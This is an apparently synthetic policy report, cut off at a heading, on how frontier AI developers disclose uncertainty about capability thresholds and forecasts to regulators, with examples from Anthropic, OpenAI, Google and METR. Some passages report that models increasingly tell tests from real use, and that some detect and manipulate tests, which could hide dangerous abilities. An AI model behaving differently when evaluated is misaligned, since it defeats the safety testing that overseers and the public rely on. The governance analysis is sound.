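# What AI developers should disclose to regulators about uncertainty in capability forecasts

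## Capability forecasts, safety frameworks and the regulators who read them

A capability forecast is an estimate of what future AI models will be able to do and when. Governments are most interested in forecasts of abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. Protections against such abilities take time to build, so governments would like some warning. The European Union already asks the largest AI developers to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk class than any they have now. No one has settled how a company should express such an estimate, or how much it should disclose about the ways the estimate could be wrong.

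Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and they have mostly based it on the computing power used in training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York began with a slightly different definition and switched to California's wording in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

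The EU AI Act's threshold is a tenth of California's. Companies can comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, in a statement at the start of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. To keep California's definitions current, the California Department of Technology must review them every year and consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training starts that the law will apply.

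A safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, describes two parts that these documents share. The company first decides what level of ability would be too dangerous without further protection, which is called the capability threshold. It then promises to add that protection, or to stop, if a model reaches the threshold. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry describes a model that gives meaningful help to a novice with basic relevant training in creating a known threat. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability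 thresholds in nine. The dangers that came up most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself.

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic introduced the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and four more joined later. Pistillo gives the deadline as the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and notes that seventeen Chinese developers made similar commitments. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Legislators had by then begun to turn the practice into law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later. That September, California's governor signed SB 53, which now legally requires large developers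 in the state to publish a framework and comply with it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the next two states to legislate. Companies have also kept revising their frameworks, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives these documents in the EU, and the Office of Emergency Services receives them in California. New York opened a registration portal in November 2026, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers must register by 1 January 2027 or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

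When the EU Code appeared, its chairs complained that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a foresight unit. The office has since become more active. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum in November 2026, and that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Still, regulators can't work out everything for themselves, because developers have training plans and early test results that no outsider can see.

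California built its law around that imbalance. In *Trust but Verify*, written with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) explains that companies choose their own risk practices because they hold much of the expertise, but they must disclose the evidence for government bodies to check. The state may change this arrangement. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations under which the state would write the baseline standards instead of the companies.

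### Four kinds of uncertain statement

Take the danger that a model will help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A developer might tell a regulator any of these things:

- Our current model cannot give that kind of help.
- A model trained with five times as much computing power will be able to.
- We expect to have that model in the first half of next year.
- If we release it with the safeguards we have planned, the chance of a mass-casualty attack will rise only slightly.

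People often run these together under the heading of "risk". They are different claims, and each can fail for its own reasons.

Claims about what a model can do now rest on tests, and a model may fail a test either because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, for example with better instructions, more tools, extra training or repeated attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A model can also look safer than it is if it behaves differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful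 help to novices with biological weapons, although they had not shown that the models would provide it. Tests can also overstate a model's ability, for example when the questions have leaked into its training data.

Developers cannot test a future model, so they extrapolate, often from scaling laws, which are regular relationships between an input such as computing power and a model's performance. Predicting a model's test score is different from predicting whether it could talk a beginner through laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting the model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A forecast based only on the size of the next training run would omit those gains.

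A developer could also be right about what a given model will do but wrong about when it will have that model. Data centres may open late, energy may run short, or AI systems may begin to speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues found it plausible that progress to 2030 would slow or plateau, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically. The date also depends on management, which can bring a training run forward or put it off. Under the EU Code, the AI Office is to treat what companies submit about future developments as subject to change.

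Harm depends on people outside the company. Someone has to want to do damage, get hold of the model, get past its safeguards and not be stopped in time. SB 53 defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, but no law can determine how likely such an incident is. Experience reveals this only slowly, because a year without an attack is roughly what one would expect whether the yearly chance is one in fifty or one in five thousand. The Code allows for this difficulty by letting developers express such estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", as well as in numbers.

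When a company merges these claims into a single figure, a regulator can't tell which situation the company thinks it is in. Suppose a developer reports a 1% chance that its models will contribute to a catastrophe next year. It could get that figure from a 50% chance that the dangerous ability arrives and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it does, or from a 2% chance that the ability arrives and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does. In the first case, the regulator should be asking today whether the safeguards will be ready. In the second, it should give more attention to early warning signs.

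The Code treats most of these claims separately. It has one provision for testing what a model can do, another for estimating when a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far, and another for estimating the probability and severity of harm. It has no separate provision for forecasting what the next model will be able to do, but covers this through the estimate of timing.

### Thresholds and forecasts

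A threshold is a rule about what to do, and a forecast is a claim about what will happen. A town on a river needs both. Under the rule in its emergency plan, crews put up the flood barrier when the gauge at the bridge reads four metres. The weather service forecasts that the river will pass four metres between six and noon tomorrow. The rule may be a bad one, but only the forecast can turn out to be false. The forecast alone doesn't require anyone to put up the barrier.

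Suppose the barrier takes ten hours to assemble and the river can rise from three and a half metres to four in three hours. A crew that follows the rule will still be assembling the barrier when the water comes over the bank. Those ten hours are the lead time, the time needed to put a safeguard in place once someone has decided on it. The town could add a safety margin by lowering its trigger to three metres. But choosing the right lower mark requires an estimate of how fast the river rises, so the margin depends on a forecast even if nobody has written it down.

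Several safety frameworks call for safeguards once a model has crossed a capability threshold. In the wording that METR collected, Amazon will apply safeguards when evaluations show that a model has crossed a threshold. That may be soon enough to add a filter on the model's answers, but it may well be too late to build security that can stop skilled thieves from copying the model. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold leaves even less time, because it calls for safeguards while the model is still in development. A company that discovers at the end of training that its model has crossed that threshold is already too late to apply them when the framework requires.

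The river comparison fails in one respect because developers control their own pace. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting release in nine. A company that would stop can create lead time when it needs it, so a poor forecast does it less harm. A company that might not stop, or that expects a rival to release a similar model in the meantime, depends more on the forecast.

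### The vocabulary of forecasts

A point forecast gives one value or date, such as "we will cross this threshold in March 2028". A range forecast gives an interval and the probability that the outcome falls inside it, such as "there is an 80% chance that we will cross it between June 2027 and December 2029". An interval without a stated probability is hard to use because the reader cannot tell how likely the forecaster thinks an outcome outside it is.

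Percentiles mark the edges of the same range. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the event will have happened, which is June 2027 in the example. The 90th percentile is December 2029. The 50th percentile, or median, is the date the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after. If the median is March 2028 and the safeguard takes nine months to build, a developer that counts back from the median will start work in June 2027. By its own estimate, there is already a 10% chance by then that the dangerous model exists.

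Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. If a forecaster gives many 80% ranges, about 80% of the outcomes should fall inside them. Nobody can judge calibration from a single forecast, since even a well-calibrated forecaster will see about one outcome in five fall outside an 80% range.

Task length is a common measure for capability forecasts. It is the time a skilled person needs for the longest tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. Because it measures the person's time, a model with a task length of one hour may finish an hour-long task in two minutes. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By the end of 2026 leading models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person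 a day or more. Developers have to report the success rate with the task length, because the tasks a model can complete half the time are much longer than those it can complete nearly every time.

### Who sees a disclosure

A developer can disclose a forecast to the regulator alone, to outside reviewers or to everyone, and the law already treats these audiences differently. Under the EU Code, signatories give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. They publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may also remove commercially sensitive material from the summary. The AI Office can therefore see a developer's estimate of when the next risk tier will arrive even if the public can't.

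California requires large developers to post their safety frameworks online and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

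Outside reviewers can check some of what developers claim. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, including a section on the risks of automated AI research, and has published its approach to protecting the confidential information it handles. The EU Code requires developers to give independent evaluators access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and developers can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. This access lets evaluators check what a company claims about present abilities, but it does not show them the training plans and internal results behind claims about the abilities it expects next year.

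## How capability thresholds work and where they fail

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a future model needs more safeguards. A developer describes an ability that would be dangerous, chooses tests to stand in for it, and decides what result will count as a warning. It then tests the model and adds safeguards if the result reaches the warning level. People in the field call this an if-then commitment. Every step takes judgement, and a mistake in an early step affects the later ones.

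### From a danger to a test score

Google DeepMind starts with the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and works back to the minimal set of capabilities needed. It calls the result a Critical Capability Level. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the first level describes a model that substantially increases a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

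No company can test for that directly, so developers use substitutes. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the document it published about the model's tests and safeguards, lists long virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, sessions in which experts tried to elicit dangerous help, and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and operates software, 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It also asked the model 108 questions about how to fix serious errors planted in published laboratory protocols.

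The developer then needs to choose a trigger. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"*, a March 2025 essay on a draft of the EU Code, shows how hard this is. If a company runs 100 copies of a model on a long, dangerous task and six succeed, should it stop training? What if 60 succeed? The right number is presumably different for a model that only staff can use than for one available to hundreds of millions of people.

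Many developers compare their models with humans, but these comparisons can give mixed results that the developer then has to interpret. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), every model tested beat the average human score of 40% on virology questions. On questions about faulty protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. On a third test, about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, the models beat 80% of the experts with doctorates but not the experts' consensus answers.

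Safeguards need a threshold as well, because otherwise a company could keep its promise to "add safeguards" by adding weak ones. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing each risk threshold with a required level of protection. A key risk indicator measures the danger, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes, and a key control indicator measures the protection, such as the share of attacks a filter blocks. When the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must reach a stated level. If it cannot, development stops until it can.

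### What a fixed threshold does well

A company that writes its threshold down early does so before it knows which product the threshold will delay. Once a model is finished and a rival is about to release one, the company always has a reason to decide that the danger is a little further off. A written threshold doesn't prevent that, but it makes the change of mind visible. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents at length, says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that for outsiders, the purpose of Anthropic's old safety levels was to constrain the company or at least force it to admit that it had broken its word.

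A threshold gives teams across a company the same target. A filter against weapons questions needs work from people who run the servers, handle customers' complaints and deal with the partners who resell the model, and most of them have other priorities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of threshold policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, believes the company's defences against misuse are stronger than they would have been without its policy. He was describing his own employer's work, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without the policy.

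Capability thresholds are also fairly easy to apply. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that otherwise argues for going further, acknowledges that testers can measure what a model does without estimating how many people want to misuse it.

### A score of 90 against a trigger of 100

Suppose a developer will apply stronger safeguards if a model's true score on a set of tests is 100 or more. The model scores 90, with a standard error (the typical gap between a measured score and the true one) of 8. The developer reports that the model has not crossed the threshold.

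The trigger of 100 is 10 points above the measured score, or 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 standard errors. If errors follow a bell curve and the developer has no other information about the model, the chance that the true score exceeds the trigger is about 11%.

Now suppose the testers also failed to bring out everything the model could do, and better elicitation would have added 8 points. The best estimate becomes 98, which is 2 points, or a quarter of a standard error, below the trigger. The chance that the model is over the trigger is then about 40%.

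A report of "not crossed" leaves out both figures. A model that scored 75, with a chance of about 0.1%, would have got the same report. A regulator who sees only that report can't tell the two cases apart, although the 40% case needs safeguards now and the 0.1% case probably doesn't.

A safety margin would help. To keep the chance of missing a real crossing to 5%, the developer should act at a measured score of about 87, or about 79 if it thinks elicitation is hiding 8 points. Under either rule, the model that scored 90 gets the safeguards. But the margin depends on the standard error, which may be too small. OpenAI warns that the intervals in its system card reflect only how the model's performance varies across repeated attempts at the same problems, and can be too narrow when there are few problems. If the real standard error in the example is 12, the 11% chance rises to 20%.

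One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed more doubt in a fuller text that it kept private. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

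### When developers could not rule a threshold out

In 2025, three companies faced a result like the 90 in the example and chose to act as if the model had crossed.

Anthropic went first, in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its package of stronger protections, before determining whether the model needed them. Its policy required those protections for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. The package included filters that detect questions and answers about making weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy out a model's large files. Anthropic kept the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

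Anthropic had the ASL-3 protections ready partly because it had anticipated that it might need them. When it released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it judged that the model did not need ASL-3 but warned that models in the near future might. The forecast was informal, with no date or probability, but it gave engineers time to build and test the protections before release.

In July, OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent "High" for biology and chemistry while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold. Each recent improvement looked minor alone, but several together could move a model past the threshold. A company can miss this cumulative effect if it compares each model only with the previous one.

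The evidence was mixed. ChatGPT Agent correctly answered four of ten difficult biology questions chosen because they depend on searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts saw substantial potential for ChatGPT Agent to help users who already had laboratory experience. But they also found that beginners would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Fortune (2025) quoted a member of OpenAI's staff who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. OpenAI later gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating in almost the same words.

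Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level as a safety margin. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. The company said it needed more evaluation to determine whether the model had reached the full level, and it added protections in the meantime. For cyberattacks, the model met the alert threshold, but the company judged that it had not reached the full level. Readers can therefore tell whether a model is close to a critical level or well below it, which a plain yes or no would not allow.

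All three companies put the burden of proof in the right place. When a mistake could kill many people and the safeguard inconveniences a few users, it makes sense to act on a 10% chance that the safeguard is needed. But this behaviour is weak evidence of what companies would do if the safeguard were expensive. Filters on weapons questions were affordable and mostly ready, whereas security that can keep out a foreign intelligence service is neither. A developer might want far more than a 10% chance before it stopped work to build that security.

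A precautionary rating also leaves the regulator guessing about probability. "We have no definitive evidence" is true at 10% and at 80%.

### Sudden jumps

Precaution works best when models approach a threshold in small steps, so that testers see them getting close. The difficulty was clear in the November 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, when Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached the company's second biology threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model describes that threshold as replacing the rare expert talent needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic judged that the previous model fell short, "with some uncertainty".

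Teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on demanding research exercises, and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 also overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but doubted that the method would predict a step change. The scores rise a little with each model, and the current models fail in recognisable ways, such as poor judgement about what is new. If someone finds a way round those failures, the ability could arrive suddenly. Mowshowitz also asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. An outsider who doesn't know that number can't tell whether 15 days was close.

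Google DeepMind runs its full set of tests on any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability, as it did with Deep Think. This catches a jump between one model and the next, but not a jump that happens after release, when users find a better way to work with a model that has already passed.

### Measuring capability or measuring risk

Some critics think developers are measuring the wrong thing, because a model's abilities are only one part of the danger. Caputo and colleagues point out that capability tests may miss the risks of models with uneven abilities and do not measure how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. Campos and colleagues object that companies rarely state how much risk they are willing to impose. Without such a limit, risk can keep rising even if each decision looks reasonable compared with the last one.

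As an alternative, Campos and colleagues propose starting with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration already sets such a limit, accepting less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying for a single plane. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the figure for AI too, through a democratic process.

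To apply such a limit, the developer writes out the steps that lead from a model to a disaster and estimates the probability of each. For example, it might ask experts which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company rose by ten percentage points. The developer then uses that task as the test. This is still a capability threshold, but the developer has explained why it is set at that level. If the safeguards improve, anyone can use the estimates to work out how far the threshold should move.

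The difficulty is that the estimates are uncertain. The model in the earlier example had between an 11% and a 40% chance of being over the trigger. Suppose experts estimate that, if it is over, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 10%. Multiplying the low figures gives a risk of about 0.1% a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 4%. If the tolerance is 1%, the developer still doesn't know whether it may proceed, and it can choose the experts who give the answer it wants.

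Caputo and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the error bars for some risks are unacceptably large, and they doubt that anyone can yet quantify how severe losing control of an AI system would be. They would use numbers where the evidence is good, written scenarios where it is not, and capability alone where neither works. They consider cybersecurity the best candidate for numbers because organisations already report attacks and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones. Campos and Papadatos worked on both papers, so the two should not count as independent support for the idea.

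Regulators can use both capability thresholds and risk estimates. A threshold is better as a trigger, because a company can act on it the day the test results arrive. A risk estimate is better for explaining why the trigger is set where it is, and it is useful to know when that estimate has a wide range.

### Vague thresholds and moving ones

A threshold can commit a company only if people can tell when a model has reached it. *ChatGPT Agent*, an online critique, argues that OpenAI's standard for high security is so vague that outsiders could not disprove a claim to have met it. It also describes the triggers for OpenAI's safeguards against misaligned models as ambiguous. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic has conceded its own capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

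Companies can also move a threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic used to have two thresholds for AI that does AI research. The lower one was full automation of the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration of progress. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced both with a single threshold close to the higher one. A model meets it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Mowshowitz wanted another threshold between the current models and that one.

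One argument for revising a threshold written in 2023 is that it may be wrong. Researchers have since learned a good deal about which abilities matter, and a company that could never revise its policy would end up enforcing old mistakes. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, welcome the revisions for this reason. They argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the industry should not settle too early on one approach.

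A company may change a capability threshold because it has learned something new or because the change benefits it, and the timing helps show which. It has little to gain from revising a threshold years before any model is near it. If it raises a threshold when its next model may cross it, it should have to explain what it learned and report how the model would have done under the old wording.

### Can one company keep a threshold alone?

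Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but moved some stronger measures, including security against theft by governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It will try to advance these recommendations but does not promise to follow them alone. It also added two documents. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company assesses the overall danger from its models and explains its decisions to proceed. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets public goals that it calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as binding.

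Karnofsky led the rewrite. Anthropic defended it mainly by arguing that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, Anthropic argued, less careful ones would take the lead and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy had an escape clause for this situation, but many readers took the promise to pause as firm.

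A second argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff a strong reason to find that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because finding that it had could oblige the company to halt its main business. Karnofsky expects more candid reports now that no particular conclusion triggers a pause.

Karnofsky's third argument came from Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, and after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. There was a wide grey zone where Karnofsky had once imagined a single line at which a company would stop and persuade the world of the danger. A company that stopped inside that zone would probably look alarmist and convince nobody.

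Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite and then warmed to it. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last option. Using the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. But they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

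Mowshowitz is harsher, arguing that the new policy requires nothing before a release. The old policy named specific protections, but the new one often recommends a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic will judge that argument itself, and a company that badly wants to release a model can convince itself that its argument is strong. Mowshowitz also notes that the commitments about competitors cover the cases where Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals have strong safeguards, but not the most likely case, in which a close rival has weak safeguards.

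The August 2026 report is an early test of the claim about honesty, and the result is mixed. Crossing the research threshold no longer threatened Anthropic with a pause, yet the public still read "not yet by a factor of 2," and the doubt appeared only in the private version. Outside reviewers did at least see that doubt. One report can't settle the matter, but this one suggests that companies have reasons to understate a result even when it wouldn't trigger a pause.

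If keeping a promise to stop would harm the company too much, it will probably break the promise or distort the evidence, so a regulator should not rely on the promise alone. It also can't rely on a company to be candid when it evaluates itself. A law that binds every developer would answer the argument about rivals, which is why Williams and Freund think Anthropic should push harder for one.

### Arguing over the line

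By November 2026, Anthropic and its critics disagreed about whether the company had already crossed the research threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the threshold's two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the increase is plausibly due to AI, and not to other inputs such as more computing power.

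Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, read METR's findings and concluded that the company already had. Mowshowitz also disputed the company's decision not to declare that Mythos 5.2 had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR took a middle position. It considered it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

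METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The interval's geometric midpoint is just under 2, so the chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold was close to even, and a yes or a no would have been equally misleading. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) adds that much of the evidence METR could not publish had several plausible readings.

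All this effort went into deciding whether 1.97 is less than 2, although the danger is almost the same on either side. The published threshold was still useful, because without it outsiders would have had much less to challenge and Anthropic would have had less reason to allow a review by METR. Effort was wasted because the process demanded a yes-or-no answer when the evidence supported a range.

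The threshold's wording makes a range hard to avoid. Anthropic meets the first condition if it either observes or expects progress at twice the old rate, so it has to make a forecast to decide whether it has crossed the threshold.

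## What company safety frameworks say about future capabilities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish safety frameworks that depend on guesses about the near future. A regulator can learn from them which abilities worry each company, roughly how it tests for them and what it intends to do after a bad result. But none of the frameworks gives a date, a range of dates or a probability for reaching the next capability threshold.

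Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its official framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The AI Office receives the full EU text, so it may have a timeline estimate that the public does not. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

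| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of threshold | Described abilities, plus a doubled rate of AI progress | Three tiers of described abilities for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Critical Capability Levels for severe harm, with lower levels for some risks |
| Safety margin | No stated size; Anthropic dropped a sixfold margin in 2024 | "Appropriate" margins of no stated size | Alert thresholds slightly below each critical level |
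| Dated capability forecast | None | None in the public summary | None |
| Named uncertainty drivers | Attackers who adapt; models that detect and manipulate tests | Better tools and elicitation after testing | Speed of progress between tests; outsiders who put more effort into elicitation |
| Plan if the forecast fails | New analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks | Updated report if the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | A response plan at each alert; possibly more frequent tests or new alert thresholds |

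The plans in the last row cover bad news in general, because a company can't publish a plan for its forecast being wrong if it hasn't published a forecast.

### What a doubled rate of progress means

Anthropic's safety framework has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could sabotage them, and one concerns AI that automates research. The company writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

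Companies have a good reason not to specify tests in their frameworks, since tests go out of date quickly. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2024, it explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. But leaving the tests open makes forecasts harder to check. If Anthropic predicted that it would cross its novel-weapons threshold in 2027, outsiders would struggle to score the prediction without knowing which test would be used.

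The research threshold is more exact. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI doubles the rate of AI progress.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples its computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these have the same effect as 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing power. Two normal years produce a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase, so progress has doubled if the developer achieves that in one year. With an 18-fold increase in one year, progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast as normal, although 18 is twice 9.

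The threshold is therefore harder to reach than it may sound. If computing power still triples and AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in a year, which would normally take three years. Anthropic warns against confusing a doubled rate of progress with doubled researcher productivity, because twice the input to research may not produce twice the result. The February wording allowed both readings, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in the policy's online version history when it clarified the threshold in April.

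Applied to Anthropic's example, METR's estimate that progress was 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before would mean a yearly increase of 17-fold to 729-fold. The answer also depends on the comparison period. Mowshowitz gives METR's as March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's baseline, from before AI contributed much to research, must have lasted at least three generations of models. If AI was already contributing much to research by 2025, the two comparisons could give different answers.

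### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecasting

To apply this definition, Anthropic has to judge how fast progress would have been without AI, whether it expects the rate to double, and whether the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy doesn't state how confident the company must be or how soon the doubling must come, so it's unclear whether a 55% chance of doubling within two years would meet the definition.

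In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI only made up for a decline in other sources of progress. For example, if the rate of progress would have halved without AI, and AI kept it at its old level, AI would have doubled the rate compared with a world without it. Anthropic would still not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. A regulator who reads "not crossed" therefore can't conclude that AI contributes little to the research. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

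Anthropic told investors in a 10 November filing that it had now met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, although it was uncertain. Zinner notes that the statements don't conflict, because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the expected course of Anthropic's research.

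Anthropic used a forecast to decide whether it had met one of its most important thresholds. The sentence announcing the decision gives no expected rate, date or probability, and a regulator would need all three to prepare.

The decision may also have exposed a gap in the policy. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. That duty may not apply yet if the company has met the threshold only because of models it expects to build.

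Google's closest equivalent is a level at which a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", making AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. A model reaches this level only after the acceleration has happened, so a forecast isn't enough. Outsiders could check a claim that this has happened more easily than a forecast, but they would get less warning. Google gives no figure for "substantially".

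OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. The tier depends on what a model can do, regardless of the pace of research. Even if AI began to speed up AI research at all three companies in the same month, they could report crossing their thresholds at quite different times.

### How much room the companies leave for error

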